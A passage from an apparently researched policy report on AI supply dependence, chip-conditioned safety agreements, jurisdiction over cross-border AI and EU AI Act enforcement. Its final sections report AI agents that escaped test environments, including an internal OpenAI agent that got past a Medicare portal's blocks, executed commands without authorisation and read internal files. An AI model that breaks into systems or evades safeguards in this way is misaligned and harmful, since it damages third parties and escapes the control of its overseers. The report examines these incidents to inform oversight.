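Models are easier to replace. Solicitors Journal (2026) advises companies not to build an essential process around one model that they might lose. Contracts offer little protection, because providers' standard terms often class a government order as beyond the provider's control and still require the customer to pay. A hospital system that can switch to an open-weight model would keep working if its usual model were shut off, though perhaps less well. Preparing such substitutes is a cheap way for a government to reduce the damage a supplier can threaten.

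Building domestic capacity takes much longer. On 3 June 2026, nine days before the model shutdown, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act and a second Chips Act. DigiconAsia reports that the first aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, or by about 17 to 25 per cent a year. The second seeks 120 billion euros of investment by 2035, or roughly 13 billion a year from 2027. Negotiations should take 18 to 24 months. If the five to seven years start when the law passes, capacity would triple between the end of 2032 and the middle of 2035.

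For the most sensitive government systems, the proposal would require that the cloud provider be completely EU-owned and EU-controlled, that its staff hold EU security clearance, and that no data leave Europe while the AI is running. A provider that meets these conditions is better protected from foreign demands for its data. But European-owned data centres still need chips, and if those chips are American, tripling capacity makes the EU more dependent on American export licences.

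Europe is a long way from making enough chips itself. It produces about 10 per cent of the world's chips, and its 2023 plan to reach 20 per cent by 2030 has not brought the promised growth, according to ČT24's *Evropská komise navrhla opatření na posílení kapacit v oblasti čipů i AI*. Total production is a poor measure of independence in AI, since a factory that makes chips for cars cannot readily replace a supplier of frontier AI chips. Solicitors Journal doubts that the EU can create a thriving AI industry through legislation and subsidies so late.

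The attempt to become independent may also provoke the pressure it is meant to remove. The State Department included "Buy European" rules for public cloud contracts among the plans it called protectionist. Burwell and Propp (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*, point out that Europeans have not agreed on whether independence requires European companies or can include trusted partners. Including partners is cheaper and less likely to start a trade dispute, but a partner could still cut off supply. Dinzeo (2026), in *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*, reports that the senior Commission official Roberto Viola presented the EU's aim as trusted cooperation with the United States, but warned that limits on model access feed the fear that others can switch a critical technology "on and off".

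Governments could instead buy together. In the earlier example, A loses sales worth 2 if it stops selling chips to B. Suppose five states like B place their orders jointly and agree that all will stop buying if A cuts off one of them. A would then lose 10, so it would find it much harder to punish a single state for its AI law. The arrangement works only if the other four would give up their chips for B's sake. It also fails when chips are scarce and other buyers are waiting.

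A buyer with something the supplier needs has a better chance. Chipmakers everywhere depend on ASML's machines, and the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said his EU counterparts agreed that the threat to ASML was a "European problem". The EU could offer steady access to those machines in return for a US promise not to withhold chips or models because of European safety rules. Such a promise would protect the EU's practical freedom without setting any safety standard. The United States would almost certainly insist on an exception for its own security, and if it alone decided when the exception applied, the EU could still be cut off suddenly.

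## Agreements that make supply depend on domestic safety rules

Under a flow agreement, State B can keep buying chips without any AI safety law as long as it guards the chips. Several researchers have proposed agreements under which a state would receive chips, or keep its customers abroad, only if its own safety rules met an agreed standard. Each government would lose some freedom to decide how safe AI must be at home, but would gain some assurance that careless developers elsewhere were not putting its people at risk. No group of states has adopted any of these proposals, which range from chips that record their use to a worldwide ban on large training runs.

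### Chips that record their own use

The least demanding proposal places the condition on the chip and requires little of the buyer's domestic law. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) suggests that governments relax export restrictions for manufacturers that build certified safety features into their chips. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, starts with three rules. The chip would keep a signed record of any training run above a set size. The most capable models could run only on approved machines, so that nobody could secretly start extra copies. The chip would also report to a licensing authority at regular intervals, or lose some of its abilities until it did.

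These rules do not limit what a developer may train or release, and a country could receive the chips without passing a safety law. A record of a training run's computing use does not show whether the model can help someone make a pathogen, so Gomes would also have an international body confirm that developers had completed safety tests. Repeated violations would lead to closer monitoring, then loss of certification, and finally perhaps export controls by the participating states. Regional organisations such as the African Union or Mercosur would do much of the checking, so that the countries that make the chips would not be the only judges.

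### Chips only for states that regulate

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes making chip sales depend on how the buyer's government regulates frontier AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). An International AI Agency would develop safety standards and check whether each country's regulation meets them. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that meet the standards. A country that failed could improve its rules and apply again.

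The domestic rules would become stricter over time. At first, companies would notify their government before a frontier training run. Later, they would have to assess the risks in advance, protect the weights against theft and let auditors see how their data centres use the chips. Regulators could eventually hold back a model that did badly in independent tests.

The agreement would leave most of the chip trade unaffected, since Belfield estimates that fewer than one in 400,000 chips is a most-advanced AI chip. It would need the active support of only a few places, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield also argues that buyers cannot protect themselves by stockpiling, because new chips soon make the old ones uncompetitive. An excluded country would therefore probably fall behind the frontier, but it could still use old chips to train a dangerous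 model, even if that model was not the best.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a similar bargain with more emphasis on rewards. The name recalls President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, in which he offered to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. The United States and its democratic allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other countries, and use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting them. A country that doesn't want to train frontier models might care more about those benefits than about access to the newest chips.

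### Certifying whole states

Trager and colleagues propose jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies that a state's AI regulation meets an agreed standard. They ask more of states than Belfield does, because they would restrict trade in AI products as well as chips and require every member to police that trade.

States would first set up an International AI Organization, which would write minimum standards with the help of national regulators, companies and researchers. Some seats on its board could go to the states with the most advanced AI industries, as happens at the IAEA for nuclear technology, and others to states with no frontier developers. The organisation could be part of the United Nations, but Trager and colleagues also consider a private non-profit body or a partnership between governments and companies.

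The organisation would then examine each state. To be certified, a state would need to have written the standards into its law and have regulators able to enforce them. Trager and colleagues sketch one possible standard, under which the state must license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres. A developer would need a licence for a model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and would have to tell its regulator in advance what data and hardware it would use. A data centre would need a licence if it held more than 1,000 advanced chips, and could not rent them to an unlicensed developer. The two thresholds are fairly consistent, because 1,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of their peak would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁴ operations.

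Certified states would refuse to import goods if any AI in the supply chain came from an uncertified state. For example, if a drug company in a certified state designed a medicine with a model from an uncertified state, other certified states would refuse to import it. The company would therefore have good reason to choose a different model.

Certified states would also refuse to sell chips and other AI inputs to uncertified ones, but they would not have to sell to every certified state. State A could still refuse to sell to a certified State B for fear of espionage. This weakens B's incentive to pass the safety law that certification requires, because passing it would not guarantee B the chips.

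Finally, a state would have to enforce both bans to keep its own certificate. Cutting off a trading partner is costly, so governments usually prefer to leave it to others. Under this agreement, a state that kept trading with an uncertified partner would lose its own access to certified markets, so states could avoid enforcement only by acting together. The same mechanism makes the agreement fragile. Trager and colleagues warn that if an important market left, others might follow, and enforcement could become voluntary or stop.

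Domestic regulators would still license companies, inspect them and punish violations, partly because international inspectors might learn technical secrets and spread them. A government could choose its own legal methods and set stricter rules than the minimum. A small state without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would have to impose any penalties itself. Matters outside the standard, such as the EU's ban on inferring workers' emotions, would remain a national choice. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a certified state could still train a dangerous model for its army or intelligence services.

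### A shared limit on training

The most demanding design gives states no choice about large training runs. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that fears superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every mental task) could cause human extinction.

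A developer who wanted to train a model using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to submit the code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller training runs would need no permission. Within 120 days, members would place every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in declared, monitored sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level.

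The United States and China would be the first members of the governing council, and each could veto the decisions of its technical staff. Members would normally approve chip sales to each other and refuse them to outsiders. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes halting training above a limit, using export controls, production quotas and licences.

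Trager and colleagues would let a developer with a licence train a model using more than 10²⁴ operations, while Scher and colleagues would forbid it. They disagree about whether anyone can judge that a very advanced model is safe. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align such models with human values. If they are right, a certificate would be falsely reassuring. Their argument is weaker for dangers that testers can already study, such as whether a model helps with cyberattacks. A government that considers superintelligence remote would also see the limit as a large sacrifice, because it is below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

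Any limit measured in operations becomes weaker as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was. At that rate, a developer two years from now could match a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today with about 1.1 × 10²³. Trager and colleagues would adjust their threshold to allow for this. Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient, which would extend their treaty well beyond chips and data centres.

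### What States A, B and C would have to change

Under Gomes's first three rules, State B could still buy chips without passing a safety law, but it would have to accept hardware in its data centre that records large training runs. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, B would have to regulate frontier AI or do without new chips. C would feel little pressure because it does not buy many advanced chips.

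Under jurisdictional certification, A would have to add licences to its reporting duty, B would need a regulator, and C would have to find out where the AI in its imports came from. C could keep its own assessment on top of the minimum. If B refused to take part, A's developer could no longer escape A's rules by training in B, because A and C would both reject the resulting model.

Under the MIRI treaty, A's developer would stop training frontier models. B's data centre could run existing models under inspection. C could still decide which AI services to admit, but would have no vote on the council that sets the limit.

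| Design | Condition | Who judges | Penalty | Freedom left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-conditioned exports, Gomes | Chips record large training runs; later, proof of safety tests | Licensing authorities and regional bodies | Restricted chips, loss of certification, possibly export controls | At first, nearly all safety rules |
| Secure Chips Agreement, Belfield | Regulation of frontier AI that meets an international standard | An International AI Agency | No large purchases of the most advanced chips | Rules for all other AI; stricter rules for frontier AI |
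| Chips for Peace, O'Keefe | Regulation of frontier AI at home | In practice, the allies that control exports | Export controls | Methods of regulation; rules for other AI |
| Jurisdictional certification, Trager and colleagues | Minimum standards in law, ability to enforce them, and bans on trade with uncertified states | An International AI Organization | Loss of chips and of export markets for AI products | Legal methods, stricter rules, military AI |
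| MIRI treaty, Scher and colleagues | No training above 10²⁴ operations; approval above 10²² | A council led by the United States and China | Loss of chips, sanctions, disruption of the project | Small training runs and rules on the use of existing models |

### What financial blacklists achieved

Governments already make market access depend on domestic rules in other fields. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others as evidence that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to have their intended effects. But governments may attach trade penalties mainly to agreements they already care about, in which case the penalties would explain only part of those treaties' success.

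The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, judges whether states do enough against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has 40 recommendations on laws and institutions, and assesses 11 outcomes to see whether the laws work. It publishes a "black" list and a "grey" list of states whose measures are weak. According to Trager and colleagues, 36 per cent of countries complied with the recommendations in 2012 and 76 per cent in 2022.

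*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) uses the FATF to study how such a list could change a country's laws. In Morse's account, banks and investors treat the list as information about risk and may restrict funding to the countries on it. A UCLA summary of her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, adds that banks inside a listed country then press their own government for new laws. The penalty therefore avoids the weakness of a threat to withhold chips, which depends on a government being willing to give up its own exports.

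In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, a paper they described as work in progress, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) reported results that cast doubt on the market explanation and said that earlier findings had done so too. A government might change its laws because the listing embarrasses it, even if no investor leaves. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to compare the money flowing into listed countries with the money flowing into similar unlisted countries. The rise from 36 to 76 per cent does not show which explanation is right, because it covers countries that were never listed.

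The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Morse expects a list to work when the organisation behind it is a credible judge and the listed countries compete for money. Countries do compete for chips, but no organisation has a record of judging AI regulation yet. Banks also have their own reasons to avoid risky countries, whereas a chip company gains from selling to a country with weak AI laws and would stop only if its government made it.

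### Ratings of foreign aviation authorities

Aviation is closer to jurisdictional certification because governments themselves control which foreign airlines can enter. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits how well states supervise their airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately assesses whether a foreign government meets ICAO standards, and can keep that country's airlines out of the United States if it does not. As in the proposal by Trager and colleagues, a careful airline can be kept out because its government fails to meet the standards.

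In May 2021, the FAA lowered Mexico's rating. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico amended its aviation law and its regulator received technical help from the FAA, which restored the rating in September 2023. This suggests that a limited penalty can lead even a large country to change its domestic law. However, it is a single case, and it does not show how much the penalty contributed and how much the help did.

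Technical help seems to matter elsewhere too. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and the country resolved a significant safety concern. An AI organisation that only imposed penalties would lack the technical help that the aviation system provides.

As further evidence, Trager and colleagues cite the fall in civil aviation accidents worldwide from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, even though passenger numbers had multiplied many thousandfold. Flying became much safer, but aircraft, navigation and weather forecasting also improved in those 75 years, so the figures are weak evidence of the ratings' effect.

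A country can refuse to let an aircraft land, but a model trained under weak rules can arrive as a file, or harm people in a country that has banned it. Aviation regulators have also learned from a long record of crashes, while governments want to prevent the worst AI disasters before the first one happens. And no great power gains a military advantage from unsafe airliners, whereas a government might accept unsafe AI to stay ahead of a rival.

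### Conditions on nuclear supply

Belfield bases the Secure Chips Agreement on Article III of the NPT, which forbids members to export nuclear material and certain equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards apply. Safeguards are checks that nobody diverts material to weapons. The article alone left a large gap, because a country could accept safeguards on an imported reactor and run a second reactor that no inspector saw. In 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material before major exports.

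A determined buyer can refuse a supplier's conditions for decades, as India did. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the United States passed a law in 1978 that made full safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. India refused them. France took over the fuel supply for India's Tarapur power station in 1982, and India also built its own reactors. In 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the condition at the urging of the United States, which by then wanted closer relations with India. India accepted safeguards on its civilian reactors but kept its weapons.

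Argentina and Brazil, by contrast, accepted full safeguards in 1991. Both wanted foreign nuclear technology, but they had also left military rule and were ending their rivalry, so it is hard to tell how much the suppliers' condition contributed.

Chip suppliers may have more power than nuclear suppliers. According to Belfield, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. A country that lost access to chips would have fewer alternative suppliers than India had.

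The safeguards that nuclear suppliers require are for security. Inspectors check whether any uranium or plutonium is missing, not whether reactors are safe to operate, so a country that fully complies with safeguards can still have a serious accident. The nuclear regime is therefore a precedent for making chip supply depend on guarding and counting chips, but it offers much less evidence that suppliers can use the same pressure to improve how other countries test AI models.

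### Whose interests the conditions serve

A supplier that can withhold chips for safety reasons can also withhold them for money or influence. In August 2025, the US government let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15 per cent of the revenue, which did nothing to make models safer and which Gomes describes as legally contested. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, advised Washington to use chips as leverage to make deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025), the think tank behind the estimate of smuggled chips, recommended that data centres in the Gulf come with safeguards to keep the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute. Buyers that read such advice will suspect that safety conditions have a second purpose.

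To limit this danger, Gomes would not let any single government or company switch off chips. Several parties would have to agree, a permanent log would record each decision for independent auditors, and the rules would expire unless members renewed them. Trager and colleagues would instead have an international body write the standard and give non-frontier states seats on its board. Both protections depend on the supplier giving up powers it now uses alone.

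### Passing the test on paper

A government that wants chips more than safety could copy the standard into its law and do little else. State B might adopt the same written rules as State A, then open a licensing office with four officials who approve every application within a day.

Trager and colleagues would therefore judge whether a state can enforce its rules as well as what the rules say, much as the FATF assesses outcomes. This helps, but outcomes are difficult to measure. They concede that nobody can easily tell whether money laundering has fallen under the FATF. It would be even harder to tell whether AI safety rules work, because a state with lax tests could go years without a disaster. Having the organisation monitor companies directly would give better evidence, but under the proposal it would do so only where a government asked, and the governments with the most to hide are the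 least likely to ask.

The certifying body would also find it awkward to fail an important member. If it withdrew the certificate of a country that hosts many data centres, every other member would have to stop trading in AI with that country. Members might prefer to overlook a weak regulator there, and smaller countries would soon notice the double standard.

### When excluded states find other chips

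Conditions give an excluded country a reason to smuggle chips, make its own or get more out of the ones it has. Belfield argued in 2024 that smuggling was relatively small and that independent production was years, if not decades, away. The 2025 estimate of chip smuggling into China suggests the first claim was too optimistic. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that the company said rivalled leading American ones. Gomes takes this as a sign that chip controls alone cannot prevent the development of highly capable models.

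Belfield's better argument is that the incentive to find other chips already exists. US controls on China offered no way to regain access by regulating AI well. A safety condition does, which gives an excluded country a reason to comply. The argument works only if the supplier would resume sales. China would have little reason to adopt American-approved safety rules if it expected the United States to keep the embargo anyway for military reasons.

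When a country leaves the system, inspectors also lose access to its data centres. If it later builds dangerous models with its own chips, the members will know less about them than if they had kept selling to it under looser conditions. A modest safety standard that a buyer accepts may therefore protect the supplying country better than a demanding one that pushes the buyer towards another supplier.

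### If the main supplier refuses to be judged

The United States has the four largest chip designers and many of the leading AI developers, so its safety rules matter more than almost any other country's. It would also have the least to fear from failing an assessment, because most other members could not manage without the chips and models they would be required to stop buying.

The nuclear treaty dealt with a similar problem by exempting the strongest states. The recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons, while IAEA inspectors verify the treaty promises of countries without nuclear weapons. Belfield expects critics to call a chip agreement unfair for the same reason. If State A were exempt, assessments would also cover B's data centre and C's regulator but not the country whose developer trains the most powerful models.

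Scher and colleagues avoid this by making the United States and China the judges and binding both to the same limit. Each would have a strong interest in watching the other, but each could block decisions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to sign.

Other states could start without the main supplier. Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group might go first and admit others later. Such a group would have few chips to withhold, but it could refuse AI products from uncertified countries. If the EU did this, American developers would risk losing a large market. European companies and hospitals would also lose the American models they use, so the EU would need good substitutes to keep the ban in place for long.

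## Which state's rules reach a cross-border AI system, and where none does

No group of states has made chip supply depend on AI safety rules, so each government still has to protect its residents with its own laws. The fourth premise of the case for agreement at the border is that each state can apply its rules to the AI systems that affect its residents. When a system runs abroad, a government needs both the right to make a rule and a way to make the developer obey it.

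International law treats a state's power to make rules separately from its power to enforce them. In 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish citizens died. When the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled in 1927 that Turkey could apply its criminal law to the collision. It also held that a state may not exercise its power on another's territory without permission, so Turkey could arrest the officer only because he had come ashore. By the same reasoning, a government may pass a law about a model in a foreign data centre, but its inspectors cannot enter the building without the host state's permission.

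### Four grounds for applying a law

Territory is the least disputed basis for jurisdiction. A state can regulate what people do, sell or use within its borders, wherever the product comes from. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) describes an EU ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Nobody may place such a system on the EU market, put it into service there or use it there, wherever its developer is based.

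A state can also regulate its own nationals abroad. State A can order its developer to report a training run in State B, because the developer is A's company. The difficulty is deciding which companies count as A's. In a 1970 case about which state may bring a claim on a company's behalf, the International Court of Justice looked mainly at where the company was incorporated. On that test, a subsidiary that A's developer sets up in B counts as B's company. A's law can still cover the subsidiary if coverage depends on the parent company, as it does under the US rule on rented chips.

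A third ground is harm or other effects within a state's territory. The EU's AI Act uses it for some foreign companies whose systems never enter Europe. If a recruitment firm in India ranks job applicants with AI and a Dutch employer uses the ranking, the firm can fall under the Act. This ground suits AI because a model can affect people far from its servers. It is also the hardest to limit, because a popular online service has effects in nearly every country.

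Finally, a state can attach conditions to goods that originate there. The US rule on rented chips works this way, so it can bind a data centre in Thailand that has no American owner. A government could use the same method for safety by forbidding anyone to train an untested model on chips that originate in its country. Other governments may resist, as they did in 1982, when the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and the United States withdrew the measures within months.

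Several grounds for jurisdiction often apply to the same model. If a developer from state A trains a model in state B and sells it to people in state C, A can act because of the developer's nationality, B because the machines are on its territory, and C because the service enters its market. All three governments could regulate the model, or none could end up doing so because each leaves it to the others.

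### What each of the three states can order

In the running example, State A has only a reporting duty for large training runs, State B only security checks at its data centre, and State C only a safety assessment for AI services. The grid lists what each government can order at each stage. "No safety rule" means the state has the power to act but has not passed a safety rule for that stage. "Weak enforcement" means it could pass one but would struggle to make people abroad obey.

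| | A, the developer's state | B, the host | C, the users' state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training in B** | Orders its developer to report the run, unless the law omits foreign subsidiaries | Could order the data centre to stop the run. **No safety rule** | Can only ask A or B for information. **Weak enforcement** |
| **Internal use by the developer's staff** | Could order tests or a halt. **No safety rule** | Could order the data centre to cut the developer off. **No safety rule** | Can prosecute harm on its soil if the developer has staff or assets there. **Weak enforcement** |
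| **Hosting** | Could put safety conditions on the chips it exports. **No safety rule** | Orders guards and customer checks, which are security conditions. **No safety rule** | Can only ask A or B to inspect the data centre. **Weak enforcement** |
| **Online service in C** | Could order its developer to test or suspend the service. **No safety rule** | Could order the data centre to switch the service off. **No safety rule** | Orders an assessment and can block a service that skips it |
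| **Weights downloaded in C** | Could forbid publication but cannot recall copies. **No safety rule** | Could order its data centres to delete copies. **No safety rule** | Can punish misuse at home but not stop copies abroad. **Weak enforcement** |

Only two of the 15 cells contain a safety rule that the state can readily enforce. A and B could fill nine of the others by passing laws, although a law on published weights would have to apply before publication. The remaining four are in C's column, and C cannot fully fill them through legislation. C wrote the strictest of the three states' rules for AI services, but its only strong power is over what enters its market, and that power matters more if the market is as large as the EU's.

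### How the AI Act applies to foreign models

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Selling online access counts, and so does publishing the weights for Europeans to download. A provider outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative inside it whom officials can contact.

All providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training content. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that providers of the most advanced models must also report serious incidents and address risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These duties existed in 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

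Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require corrective steps and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says that the Commission can evaluate a model even before release. In extreme cases, it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million.

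By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly confirmed only requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. More than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content had to provide them and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Other requests concerned safety, external testing and monitoring after release.

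On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from test environments. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by browsing websites and running code. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office asked how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that newer models are harder to monitor.

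Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the replies. After four months, the Commission had used only the mildest of its powers, and its power to take a frontier model off the market remained untested.

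### What the EU cannot stop abroad

The EU's AI Act does not apply to a model that an American developer trains in Texas and uses only within the company, because nobody has placed it on the EU market. The same is true of a model sold only to American customers. Europeans can still suffer if an agent running on either model breaks into their hospitals' computers.

The Act is less clear about a company that sells one model in Europe while testing another at home. It excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but it requires providers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks from those models' "development". The people Bloomberg spoke to said the Commission could, despite the exemption, treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under that reading, a company that sells any advanced model in Europe would be accountable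 under the Act for some of its experiments elsewhere. Otherwise, the Act may not cover the most dangerous stage of testing.

Taking a model off the European market would stop Europeans from buying the service, but the developer could keep running the model in Texas, and an escaped agent could still attack a European server. A recall also cannot delete weights that people have downloaded.

The European Commission cannot easily collect a fine from a company with no money or business in the EU, and American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties. When an AI system's maker is hard to reach, officials can turn to companies that are easier to find. On the day the ban on sexual images took effect, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep illegal apps from European users, The Brussels Times reports. Going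 through these companies may work for an app that depends on an app store, but it would not stop an agent that connects directly to a server.

The AI Office also depends on companies for information. At the end of July 2026, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about hacks by their models before making the hacks public, which is better notice than many governments received, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But in November, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told journalists that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, ECO reports. An open letter that Uuk describes also complains that the Act's strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Its signatories want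 the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment.

EU law can also conflict with American law. During the 19 days in June when the United States barred foreigners from Claude Fable 5, the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers. If the United States issued a similar order now and the AI Office asked to evaluate the model, Anthropic could not comply with both. It would probably obey its home government and risk a fine in Europe.

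### The break-in at the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows what can happen when a developer is slow to notify a foreign government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of a test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

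The portal blocked some of the agent's requests, but the agent found a way around the blocks. It made the server carry out instructions without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. It saw information including aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records, and ministers called the impact minor.

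OpenAI discovered the break-in by 12 August, while reviewing earlier tests after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. On 10 September it notified Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, through an email address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September.

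| Period in 2026 | Length | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | OpenAI; Services Australia from 11 September; the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency, from 15 September; the responsible minister's office from 17 September |

OpenAI told ITPro that it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). A faster report would have saved up to 29 days. It could not have shortened the period before OpenAI noticed the break-in, which lasted almost twice as long. The last nine days were a delay within the Australian government.

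### Which laws applied in the Medicare case

Australian law could reach the break-in because the Criminal Code prohibits unauthorised access to restricted data and can apply to someone abroad if the result of their conduct occurs in Australia. Proving intent would be harder. The offence requires a person who meant to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI says the break-in was unintentional. A court cannot convict an AI agent, so prosecutors would have to show fault in the company or its staff.

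HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law, but no court has ruled on this. It also says that the Australian Federal Police had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government owned the portal and could have reported one itself. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke says nobody should be able to argue in their defence that they did not know "the computer was loaded".

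Australia also had no rule requiring OpenAI to tell anyone. Its privacy law makes organisations report serious breaches of personal information they hold, but that duty would fall on Services Australia rather than the intruder, and no personal information is known to have leaked. According to an internal brief for the minister, the incident had no regulatory implications. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

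American law added little. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing computers without authorisation, and it can cover a computer abroad if its use affects American commerce or communication. Prosecutors would face the same question of intent, and no American charge over the portal is publicly known. California's frontier AI law requires reports of some incidents, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the reports go to Californian officials. Neither law required OpenAI to inform Australia.

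### What the parliamentary inquiry learned

A joint committee of the Australian parliament that was already studying AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, on 6 October. He apologised and said the company should have told the people affected much sooner. He also agreed that Australia might not have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The hearing did not settle whether anyone had broken the law.

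The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear. The committee had no practical way to make him travel from the United States. Kwon came voluntarily, so what parliament learned depended partly on the company's wish to repair its reputation.

Only OpenAI could carry out the search that revealed the break-in. It was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data with about 7,000 chips, costing more than 500,000 US dollars a day, and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. An Australian regulator could have studied the portal's logs if it had known where to look, but it had no access to OpenAI's records.

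Voluntary practice improved after the scandal. Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and the company reported a later hack in New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. Anthropic told the committee it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases in Australia. But a developer could have stayed silent without breaking any Australian reporting rule.

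The government wants to change this. On 10 November, it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own officials but did not publish their findings. The recommendation on notice, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese went further and said reporting would be mandatory. He also promised an AI safety regulator that could evaluate models and impose penalties. Officials will consider making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent such conduct, which might avoid the problem of intent. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

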